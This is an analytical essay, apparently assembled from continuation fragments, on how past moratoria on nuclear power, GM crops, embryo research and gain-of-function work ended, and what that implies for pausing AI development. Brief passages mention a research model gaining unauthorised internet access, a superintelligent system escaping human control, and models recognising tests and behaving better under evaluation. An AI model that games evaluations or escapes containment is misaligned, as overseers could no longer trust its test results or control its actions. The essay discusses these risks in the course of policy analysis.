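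Memories of the accidents have faded too. In a June 2026 survey, about 55 percent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. In a 2024 Swiss poll, 53 percent favored lifting the ban. Such majorities could disappear after another accident, as Berlusconi's did in 2011, and a company that needs ten years to build a reactor and sixty to earn its money back has to consider that risk.

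The bans therefore weakened mainly because they had become more expensive to keep, as the encryption controls had in the 1990s. This gives the asymmetry argument weaker support than it seems to, because a government that responds to energy prices may lift a restriction that is still justified when prices rise, or keep one that is no longer justified while energy is cheap.

Opponents of nuclear power deny that the reasons for the bans have faded. The Congressional Research Service (2025) observes that even peaceful use of nuclear power is inherently controversial, because a reactor creates highly radioactive material that must not overheat or escape. One expert told GAO that the industry could hardly rely on the very low probability of a disaster when the public had already lived through two serious accidents and many people bet on similar odds in state lotteries every week.

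The waste argument against nuclear power has weakened in some places. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel and Sweden has started on one, which suggests the problem has a technical solution. Italy and the United States still have no permanent site, so people there can reasonably object to making more waste. Several US states forbid new plants until a disposal route exists.

The Swiss opponents are an alliance of left-wing and centrist parties (Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026)). They put more weight on money, and say that new plants would cost billions, hold back renewable energy and make the country dependent on foreign suppliers. The record at Vogtle and Flamanville supports them on cost. But high cost alone is an odd reason for a ban, because there is no need to forbid an investment that no company wants to make.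 It is a better reason if the state will have to pay, as Sweden's loans and guarantees suggest it probably will.

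## The view that the form of a restriction decides how long it lasts

Bostrom thinks the prospects of an AI pause depend on who imposes it and how much of the world it covers. Barnett fears that a pause would become a ban, and others expect it to collapse, but both sides often discuss pauses as if they were all alike. If Bostrom is right, the people who draft a slowdown have some control over whether anyone can end it later, and earlier restrictions should show which provisions have worked.

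### Three kinds of pause

A company that reaches a dangerous level of capability six months before its rivals can spend up to six months on extra precautions and still be first. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, so nobody has to vote to end it. It needs no regulator, so it creates no office with the power to prolong it. If the case for caution is strong enough, the competitor might agree to wait too, but then the next company to reach that level would also have to agree. AI companies have already begun and ended a few short pauses of their own.

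Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, although it is bound to be short. When he wrote, it was unclear which company was ahead, and he put the lead at a small number of months. A pause of a few months could still help a lot if it came at the right time. In one of his models, safety research speeds up sharply once developers have built the system they are worried about, because researchers can then study it directly. The fastest gains last for weeks or months, and good progress continues for about another year. After that, waiting improves safety much less.

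A government moratorium also holds back the domestic competitors that would have ended the company's pause. It continues until officials or legislators act, and they may have reasons to delay. Bostrom therefore thinks it could last longer and is more likely to last too long. Rivals abroad would still put pressure on the government. A tightly enforced international prohibition would stop those rivals too, so he thinks it carries the greatest risk of becoming a permanent abandonment of advanced AI.

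A worldwide ban, if it worked everywhere, would also cut off evidence from other countries, because none could go ahead and show that the technology was safe. With past restrictions, European regulators could learn from years of American GM harvests, and American software companies could point to foreign encryption products.

An international agreement can have an end date, however. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centers were idle.

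He also thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if it comes from technocratic pragmatism than if it comes from a general political mobilization against AI. One likely reason is that an agency that halted training because it lacked a particular safety test can let training resume when it has the test, while a politician who came to power with a movement that finds the idea of superintelligence shameful would have to turn against that movement. The recombinant DNA rules fit this account, since biologists asked for them and NIH could relax them without turning against anyone. But people mobilize against the technologies they dislike most, and restrictions on those technologies would probably last longer no matter who started them.

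### Switzerland's five-year moratorium

In November 2005 Swiss voters banned the growing of GM crops for five years. The proposal was a popular initiative, which citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. The moratorium came from a public campaign, which on Bostrom's view should have made it last, but it also had a sunset clause, which should have made it easier to end. Parliament has renewed it every time it was about to expire. SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the Swiss government's expert committee on biosafety, gives the current end date as the end of 2030.

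| Decision | New end date | Purpose or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, 2005 | November 2010 | Five years of farming without GM crops |
| First renewal | November 2013 | Time for scientific work |
| Second renewal | End of 2017 | Part of a wider package on farm policy |
| Third renewal | End of 2021 | Time for rules to protect GM-free farming and consumer choice |
| Fourth renewal | End of 2025 | Time for a proposal on newer breeding methods |
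| Fifth renewal | End of 2030 | Time for a law on newer breeding methods |

The government proposed the first renewal of the moratorium to gain time to develop the science, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). In 2012 a national research program reported finding no harm to health or the environment from GM plants, but parliament renewed the moratorium soon afterward.

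By 2016 the Swiss government was mainly concerned with consumers' freedom of choice. According to the Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, it proposed confining GM crops to particular areas and intended to draft rules if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest. Parliament rejected the GM areas and kept the ban.

The latest renewal of the Swiss GMO moratorium was first proposed as a two-year extension, which a committee of the upper house backed in October 2024. The government was drafting a special law on new breeding methods at the time and hoped to send it to parliament in early 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*). The government then argued for a five-year extension, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42 (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*).

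Renewal was easy because the moratorium's supporters already had a majority. Swiss farmers gave up little, and the moratorium never covered field trials or imports of GM food and feed. The sunset clause may even have helped the ban survive, because a legislator who would hesitate to ban GM crops permanently can still vote for four more years. The extensions have grown from three years to five.

The deadlines did have some effect. *Gene Technology Act*, a Swiss account of the decision, reports that when parliament agreed to the fourth renewal, it also told the government to propose by mid-2024 how the country could authorize newer breeding methods according to their risk. A permanent ban would have given nobody a fixed occasion to ask for that. The sunset clause has therefore led to work on an exemption much like the one the EU adopted in 2026, but it has not ended the original restriction.

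### A ban that Congress renews every year

American restrictions on embryo research have an even shorter life on paper. Congress attaches them to annual spending bills as riders, provisions that expire when the year's funding does. The best known, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, forbids the use of federal health funds to create human embryos for research or to destroy them in research. Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* traces it to a 1994 NIH panel that recommended funding some of this work. The House never voted on the amendment separately. It became law in January 1996 as part of a spending bill, just after two government shutdowns, when few members wanted another delay.

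Every annual health spending act since then has included the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026). For fiscal year 2026, the president's budget and both committees' bills kept it. Congress has renewed it 30 times in a row. Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future* notes that Congress renews the amendment as part of a batch, without a separate vote each year.

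The yearly expiry means little because the people who write a new spending bill usually start from the old one, so in practice the rider stays unless somebody acts to remove it. In 2019 a draft House bill left out a similar rider, which since fiscal year 2016 had kept the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve heritable changes to human embryos. The Appropriations Committee put it back by voice vote, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported. The same prohibition appears in the spending bill for fiscal year 2027, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

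Congress would not drop Dickey-Wicker, so officials looked for ways around it. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used private money to create the first line of human embryonic stem cells, which can go on dividing in the laboratory. Harriet Rabb, a government lawyer, reasoned that the cells were not embryos, so the government could fund work on existing lines. President George W. Bush limited the money to lines that existed by August 9, 2001, and President Obama removed that limit in 2009. A federal judge blocked the funding in 2010, but an appeals court let it continue. Laboratories that relied on the exemption had reason to worry about losing their funding for more than a decade.

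Supporters of the embryo riders object to the research on moral grounds, which no laboratory result could refute. The rider on needle exchanges, which give drug users clean syringes, is a better test of whether evidence can end a restriction. Congress first barred federal money for the exchanges in fiscal year 1990, partly from fear that they would encourage drug use. In 1998 the health secretary announced that research had shown they reduced HIV infections without encouraging drug use, but the ban stayed. Congress dropped it for two years from fiscal year 2010 and then restored it. Congress partly relaxed the ban in fiscal year 2016, about 18 years after the finding, following an outbreak of HIV among drug users in Indiana. Federal money can now pay for the programs in places at risk of such an outbreak, but still not for the needles.

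### Do sunset laws end programs?

American states have tried sunset clauses on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within five years. Typically, an agency or licensing board closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews and renews it. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results in 1990 and found that about a dozen states had already repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and most agencies survived them.

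Texas kept its law and has used it to review several hundred agencies since 1977. It abolished about 40 of them outright and merged roughly 50 more into others. The reviews also led to many changes in how the surviving agencies worked. Abolition is uncommon, but it happens more often than it would without required reviews.

Licensing rules are closer to technology restrictions than whole agencies are, and they seem harder to end. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, even though sunset reviews had often recommended it. License holders usually came to defend the rules.

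### California's condition for new reactors

In June 1976 California's legislature banned new nuclear plants until somebody solved the problem of their waste. It acted a few days before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure, so the law was partly a legislative compromise and partly a response to mass mobilization. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the ban can end only if the state's energy commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for disposing of high-level waste and the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission then reports to the legislature, where either house has a limited time to reject the finding.

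The commission reviewed the evidence early and found that the condition had not been met. In March 1978 it refused a request from three utilities to reconsider, according to a memo held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a national repository, but Nevada fought the project and the Obama administration stopped it. California's ban has now lasted 50 years. The law requires only an approved method, not a working repository, but even an approved method depends on the federal government, which California cannot compel to act and which faces no penalty if it fails.

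The condition for lifting a restriction can also gradually stop matching the reason for it. When the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, it accepted that California's purpose was economic. The concern was that a utility with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut its reactors, which would be expensive for customers. Plants have since stored spent fuel on their own sites for decades. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes this arrangement as temporary. The economic danger now looks smaller than it did, but the condition is no closer to being met.

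Defenders of the ban reply, with good reason, that the waste still has nowhere to go. As written in early 2026, the bill AB 2647 would have exempted reactor designs that federal regulators licensed after January 1, 2005. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) objects that the bill's supporters called the law outdated but said little about waste, the problem the law was written to address. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reports that legislators replaced the exemption with a study. The governor signed the bill in September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026). The ban stays in place, and the state will assess whether new reactors could help it reach 100 percent carbon-free electricity by 2045.

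### How other states got rid of similar laws

Sixteen states have restricted nuclear power since the 1970s, according to the US Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power, describes four legal forms of restriction: an outright ban, a requirement for the legislature's approval, a requirement for a popular vote, and a ban until the country has a permanent repository for waste.

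New Jersey had a waste condition much like California's. Its 1973 law required a disposal method that met federal standards, which no company could provide. Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the state replaced this with a requirement for safe storage that complies with federal rules. Kentucky had already made a similar change, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026). Both states decided to accept storage, which companies could already manage. NIH had more success with its halt on recombinant DNA work because biologists allowed from the start for either better knowledge or adequate containment.

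Wisconsin became the first state to repeal its restriction in 2016, and Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia, Illinois and New Jersey have since followed. Of the restrictions in force at the start of each year, none were lifted for four decades, and an average of about 4 percent a year have been lifted since 2016. This jump is a reason not to treat the annual chance of lifting as constant. No repository had opened when these states acted, and governors mentioned electricity prices, climate targets and new technology.

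Eight states still have statewide restrictions, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. The form of the law explains only part of the difference between states. California and New Jersey had similar conditions for half a century, then New Jersey changed its condition while California ordered a study. A poorly chosen condition can keep a restriction in force for decades, but legislators can still rewrite it when they want electricity badly enough. Some legislators may also want new restrictions. When New Jersey lifted its ban, a New York state senator was planning a bill for a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects.

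### The gain-of-function pauses

In the American pause on gain-of-function research, the government itself controlled the condition for ending the restriction. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers to stop existing work voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had adopted a policy for reviewing such research. It affected 21 projects at first, and NIH later exempted 10 of them.

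Writing the policy took more than three years. NIH hired a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board drew on that study for its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The procedure required a panel of officials to consider any proposal likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The panel asked, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question.

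Officials replaced the pause with supervision, as happened with recombinant DNA, without concluding that the research was safe. Supervising research is easier than proving that a danger has gone. It probably helped that experts and officials had started the pause, since few voters had heard of it and no movement was campaigning to keep it.

The argument returned after the Covid-19 pandemic, when many Americans came to suspect that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In May 2024 the White House published a broader review policy. On May 5, 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House had written a stricter replacement. The order gave officials 120 days, but that deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. Because the order set no other end date for the suspension, the delay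 prolonged it.

A deadline for writing a policy is therefore very different from a deadline for ending a restriction. Under the 2025 order, a delay by officials hurts the researchers waiting for money. If the suspension had expired after 120 days, its supporters would have had a reason to finish the policy on time.

### How proposed AI restrictions would end

Proposals for slowing AI differ widely in their conditions for ending restrictions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), one of the more technical proposals, recommends temporarily halting the training of any model that needs more than a set amount of computation. Three others are the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the plan Amodei published in November 2026.

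| Proposal | Who decides when it ends | On what evidence | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | It names nobody | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | The prohibition continues |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty | A council of 15 countries can relax the limits | The council's own judgment | The limits continue |
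| Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap on training | An expert panel can revise the cap | Tests of what models can do with a given amount of computation | The cap stays the same but restrains less as algorithms improve |
| Amodei's wait between models | The calendar | None needed | The wait ends after perhaps 60 to 90 days |

The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence would be difficult to meet together. If Europe had applied them to GM crops, the condition of scientific consensus would arguably have been met by 2010, but the condition of public support would still be unmet. The statement also doesn't say how many scientists make a broad consensus, though a short public appeal can leave such details to legislators. A legislature that copied the wording into law would have to name a body to decide whether the conditions had been met and set a deadline for its decision. California named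 such a body but set no deadline.

The draft treaty has no end date, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a very long wait, but its voting rules make it easier to loosen the limits gradually than that suggests. Suppose each of the 15 council members independently has a 40 percent chance of wanting looser training limits. The chance of a simple majority, at least eight members, is then about 21 percent. It would be about 3 percent if the treaty required two thirds, and about one in a million if it required unanimity. Real governments would influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the voting rule could matter more than the absence of an end date. On most GM crops, the EU's governments never reached the majority they needed, either for or against.

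A cap on computation has something like a built-in sunset clause, even if the regulators who set it don't want one, because developers learn to do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds a year. At that rate, after five years developers could do under the cap what once took 243 times the computation it allows. Al Ramiah and colleagues regard this as a weakness. They want experts to revise the cap regularly and regulators to have the power to change it quickly, as the European Commission can change the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without the full approval of parliament. Regulators could also use that power to raise the cap if AI turned out to be safer than people feared. But the experts' routine work would be to tighten the cap, so a government that wanted a way to end the restriction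 would also need to specify a test for loosening it.

Amodei's wait would come before a much stronger model helped to build the next one. It is the only one of these restrictions that would end without anyone having to declare AI safe, and its length fits the period of weeks or months in which Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest. But the law requiring the wait would stay in force after each wait ended. If a company normally needs 180 days to produce a much stronger model, a 90-day wait each time would stretch the cycle to 270 days and slow progress by a third for as long as the law lasted. If AI later cut the normal cycle to 30 days, the same wait would stretch it to 120 days and slow progress by three quarters. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, and each block would need its own exit terms.

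### The case against easy exits

People who fear a catastrophe have good reason to distrust restrictions that expire automatically. Under a sunset clause, a restriction ends if the legislature fails to renew it, even when the danger remains. The federal program that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a senator objected to passing the extension quickly, and Congress left for its summer break.

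Ending a restriction early can also look harmless for a long time. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983 and decided to license them again only in 2024, after investigators had found about 190 decaying bodies at a single funeral home. The state could still correct its mistake, but if a superintelligent system escaped human control, there might be no legislature left to do so.

With a fixed end date, companies also know how long they have to wait. They can keep their staff, buy chips and prepare a large training run for the first day after the pause, as the Soviet Union prepared nuclear tests before it resumed testing in 1961. An uncertain end would discourage some of that preparation, but it would drive away the investors and engineers an industry needs to restart.

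Lifting a restriction on evidence seems safer than lifting it on a date, but weak tests could make it nearly as risky. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe would pass a single test 80 percent of the time. If its risk stayed the same and the results were independent, it would pass three in a row about half the time. Regulators would have to require 14 passes in a row to bring its chance of passing them all below 5 percent. A system with only a 1 percent risk would pass all 14 about 87 percent of the time.

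A demanding condition can therefore let most of the safer systems through, provided that regulators have enough good tests and somebody is obliged to run them. Bostrom thinks a policy that responds to test results should do better than any fixed delay, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on those results. Companies would press for fewer tests, and cautious officials could always ask for another.

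Legislators could also combine a date with a test. A law might raise the cap on training slightly every six months unless an independent regulator published specific evidence against the increase. The restriction would then loosen slowly by default, and the regulator could stop an increase without a new law. Someone who thinks one increase too many could kill everyone would still want the opposite default, with the cap staying where it is until the regulator approves an increase. A deadline for the regulator's decision and a right to challenge delays in court would then at least make it harder to leave an application unanswered, as the European Commission did with the one for maize 1507.

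## How an AI slowdown resembles these cases and how it differs

Governments and companies have already restricted AI several times, and these cases are the closest evidence available on how long restrictions on AI last. None of them was a general slowdown, and some had more to do with privacy or trade than with catastrophe.

| Restraint | Start | End | Cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | March 30, 2023 | April 28, 2023 | OpenAI made changes the regulator had asked for |
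| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | January 2025 | A new president revoked it |
| US rule on exporting AI chips | January 2025 | May 2025 | The new administration refused to enforce it |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Due in August 2026 | Postponed in July 2026 | Technical standards and national authorities were not ready |
| OpenAI's pause of some training | August 2026 | After two weeks | The announced period ran out |
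| OpenAI's pause of its most capable models | September 20, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | The company had tightened its containment |

Italy's block on ChatGPT went much as the halt on recombinant DNA had. The country's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT went offline there. The Garante's statement *ChatGPT* listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of April. It had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. OpenAI sent the regulator a note on what it had changed, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), and the service came back after four weeks. A stricter age check could wait until September, and the investigation continued. The regulator could quickly replace the ban with supervision because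 it had asked for things a company could do in a month.

OpenAI's September pause also ended with containment. The company stopped training and evaluating its strongest models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When it resumed eleven days later, it had cut its frontier training off from the live internet. The biologists at Asilomar had likewise settled for containment, but they then had to follow NIH's guidelines, whereas OpenAI decided for itself that its precautions were good enough. OpenAI's August pause covered only some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward.

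The American rules ended for reasons that had little to do with whether AI had become safer or more dangerous. The 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it in his first batch of executive orders, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. The chip rule would have required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained system). The Commerce Department dropped it two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites burdens on companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries.

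The department ended the chip rule in practice by not enforcing it, but never repealed it. A year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and officials had not taken the steps needed to remove it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A later administration could still try to revive it.

In Europe, legislators postponed restrictions on AI before they took effect. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on companies whose systems help decide things like who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but legislators moved them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards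 and late preparations by national governments. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether companies had the tools to comply, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law uses fixed dates. Fixed dates are clearer, but legislators could postpone them again.

None of these six restraints ended because someone showed that AI in general was less dangerous than people had feared. The halt in Italy and OpenAI's September pause ended because the company involved fixed the specific problem that had prompted each one. The others ended because of politics, poor preparation or the passing of a date.

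The list is also biased toward short restraints, because governments have regulated AI for only a few years. A rule adopted in 2023 that will last until 2073 cannot yet be distinguished from one that will end soon.

### Restraints that may last

The best candidates are local restrictions on data centers. On November 3, 2026, American voters in 10 states decided 41 measures that would restrict data center construction in various ways, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of data centers complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

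These votes are the closest thing in AI policy to the referendums Freitas-Groff studied. If they follow the same pattern, many will still be in force decades from now, after most people have stopped thinking about them. But his main sample was close statewide votes, and town measures may not last as long.

Proof that AI was safe would not remove the reasons for these local measures, since data centers would still use just as much electricity. Bostrom points out that taxes on data centers would probably slow AI a little even if governments adopted them for other purposes. Forty-odd local measures can't slow AI much while companies are free to build in the next county. If hundreds of places passed them, they might begin to resemble a de facto ban.

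The EU also added a restriction in the same law that postponed others. From December 2026, the law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban will probably last, but only because people are likely to keep wanting it.

### Five points of comparison

Five features of the earlier cases affected how their restrictions ended, and AI differs from all three main cases on at least some of them.

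| | Recombinant DNA | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone show that it is safe? | Yes, for the commonest laboratory strain | Largely, for approved crops | Partly, since rare disasters remain possible | Not yet, for the most advanced systems |
| Do skills and equipment survive a pause? | Yes | Mostly, though companies left | Poorly | Probably, for a few years |
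| Who profits from keeping the rule? | Hardly anyone | Sellers of GM-free food | Sellers of other electricity | Few people so far |
| What does a rival gain by going ahead? | A lead in research | Cheaper crops | More secure electricity | Possibly a decisive advantage |
| Can a newer technique get past the rule? | Rarely | Yes, after a new law | In Italy, perhaps | Yes, without anyone changing the law |

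Safety will probably be harder to show for AI than it was for any of the other technologies. The *E. coli* strain K-12 stayed much the same between experiments, so biologists could learn something about the next experiment from a thousand uneventful ones. Each new AI model is a different system, and the one people fear most does not exist yet. In this respect AI is closer to the outdoor releases of modified organisms, where evidence about one organism was of little use in judging another.

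People also draw opposite conclusions from existing models. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* observed in 2023 that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, which counted against an older argument that people could never specify their values precisely enough for a machine. A commenter replied that systems like GPT-4 had no motives, so nobody had yet learned how an AI's motives would carry over to new situations. Unlike reactor engineers, AI researchers can copy a model and test it millions of times without risking a meltdown. But the tests would be much less informative if a model could recognize them and behave better than usual.

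AI should restart far more easily than nuclear power. A trained model is a file that lasts as long as someone stores it, and programmers who spend a pause working on smaller systems would not forget how to build large ones. OpenAI stopped and restarted within two weeks, while the builders of Vogtle had to relearn how to build reactors at enormous expense. Restarting AI after several decades would be harder, because chips wear out and their makers would turn to other customers. New data centers and power plants also take years to build, so the local bans could delay a recovery even after a national pause ended.

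Hardly anyone yet depends on an AI restriction for a living, partly because none has lasted. Probably few companies reorganized their business around a chip rule that never reached its compliance date. The AI Act may be different. Law firms such as A&O Shearman and Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), already publish guides to its changing requirements, and a company that has paid to comply may not want its competitors excused. Local bans could also produce defenders soon, since the owner of an existing data center would face less competition if nobody could build another nearby.

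Rival countries would gain much more by defecting from an AI slowdown than they did from growing GM maize. Barnett suggests that a country developing advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He may be exaggerating, but a government would have a strong reason not to hold back even if it were unsure of such a gain. A government might also exempt its armed forces from a pause. Bostrom warns that this would push development out of civilian companies and into the military, with less public scrutiny and perhaps less competent work on safety.

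Rivalry does not always loosen restrictions, however. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the United States withdrew a draft rule that would have required its approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. But at the end of May the US government clarified that selling advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies requires a license, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants stronger controls. Governments have an interest in slowing a rival while leaving their own companies free. A restriction aimed at another country may therefore last much longer than one a country places on itself, and an international slowdown would need countries to restrict themselves.

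Breeders could not escape the EU's GM rules with edited plants until legislators passed a new law, whereas a more efficient AI model could stay under a cap on training computation without any change in the law. Developers can also get better answers without a larger training run by spending more computation when a model is in use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that progress ran slightly ahead of its earlier trend after September 2024, probably because of models that reason at length before they answer. A cap written before then might not have covered this method.

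Regulators exempted gene-edited plants partly because breeders had altered them less than GM crops. A more efficient way to train AI, however, would let developers stay under a cap on computing power and still produce the abilities the cap was meant to prevent, whether or not the danger had passed.

### How much an overhang grows in two years

Suppose governments forbid companies to train more powerful models for two years but let researchers keep looking for better methods. Ho and colleagues compared the test scores of 179 models on one scale. Their central estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell sixfold a year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues cited. At that rate, a developer would need one thirty-sixth as much computation after two years, so a result that had taken 36,000 chips would take 1,000 chips the same length of time.

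The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It is based on three families of models, which together are consistent with anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of two to six times a year, which would make the two-year factor between 4 and 36.

The same scale gives some idea of how big the jump in ability might be. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would have brought about 0.3. Two years of research without larger computers would therefore allow a jump of around 0.6 points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If companies also kept adding computing power at the usual pace, the total would be about 1.1 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. People had more than two years to get used to the models in between, but after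 a pause the whole jump might arrive in the few months it takes to train a model.

Barnett expects extensions because an official asked to end the pause would know that doing so could bring a sudden jump in AI capability. Officials did not face this problem with GM crops or nuclear power, since a reactor left unbuilt in 1990 did not become more powerful during the delay. The size of the jump also depends on what the pause forbids. If it limits only the size of training runs, companies could release a better model within the limit every few months, and people would see much of the improvement gradually.

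A growing overhang would also make the pause harder to enforce. At first, inspectors would have to watch only groups of 36,000 chips, but after two years they would have to watch groups of 1,000, which many more companies and universities own. Hardware also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper concludes that inspectors must either watch a large share of the world's computing power from the start or keep increasing the share they watch. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a training run from $600 million at the start of the pause to about $10 million at the end. Officials could become more afraid to lift the pause while it became easier for others to break.

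All this assumes that research continues at its present speed, but a pause might well slow it. Researchers test many ideas in large, expensive experiments, which investors would have less reason to fund. Ho and colleagues also say that methods may improve faster at larger scales, so banning the largest training runs could remove some of the gains. If the yearly improvement fell from sixfold to twofold, methods would improve only fourfold in two years, and the same result would still take 9,000 chips.

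Governments could shrink the overhang further by restricting the research directly, but this would also slow some of the safety work that the pause was supposed to allow. AI could instead enlarge the overhang. If automated researchers doubled the speed of progress during a two-year pause, the pause would bring four years of improvement, or a factor of nearly 1,300.

### How long a needless rule would stand

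If a rule has a 30 percent chance of being lifted each year once the danger has gone, the probability that it still stands ten years later is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent.

The table also shows how the wait would affect people alive today, in an example that uses Bostrom's average remaining lifespans of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Suppose launching now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and three years of work would remove that risk. Launching at once gives people alive today an average of 1,120 more years. Slowing down for three years and then launching promptly gives them about 1,300, so the slowdown is worth having. The last column gives the average if the rule then stays in force for no reason.

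| Annual chance of lifting | Chance the rule stands after 10 years | Average needless wait | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3 percent | 3 years | 1,200 years |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 20 years | 880 years |
| 0.5 percent | 95 percent | 200 years | 250 years |

The slowdown and launching at once break even at about 15 percent. At 30 percent the slowdown is still better, and at 0.5 percent it is far worse, because most people alive today would die waiting.

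The result in the middle case is uncertain because it depends on the death rate. An average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the present figure is about 0.75 percent because much of the world is young. At the lower rate, the slowdown comes out ahead in the 5 percent case too, and the break-even point drops to about 3 percent. The right figure is somewhere between the two, since people alive today would grow older as they waited. A higher initial risk also favors waiting. At 50 percent, launching at once gives only 700 years, and the slowdown comes out behind only if the rule is of the most persistent kind. Waiting also looks better if people value the later centuries of a very long life less than the next few decades, as Bostrom thinks most do.

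Each of these rates is close to one from a past case. NIH exempted K-12 four years after specialists agreed that it was harmless, which is roughly what a 30 percent chance a year would produce. American states have lifted about 4 percent of their nuclear restrictions a year since 2016. The policies Freitas-Groff studied were lifted at an average rate of less than 0.5 percent a year, though the reasons for many of them still held.

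If the three rates are equally likely to be right, the average needless wait is 74 years, nearly all of it because of the 0.5 percent rate. The forecast should become more pessimistic the longer the rule lasts. If the rule were still in place after ten years, the probability that the 0.5 percent rate was right would have risen from 33 to 60 percent, and the chance of the rule ending in the following year would have fallen from about 12 to under 3 percent. This estimated chance can fall even if no official becomes more cautious.

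Readers who give full weight to future generations will find these waits much less alarming. By Bostrom's old utilitarian estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. At that rate, reducing the risk by one in five million would justify a needless wait of 200 years.

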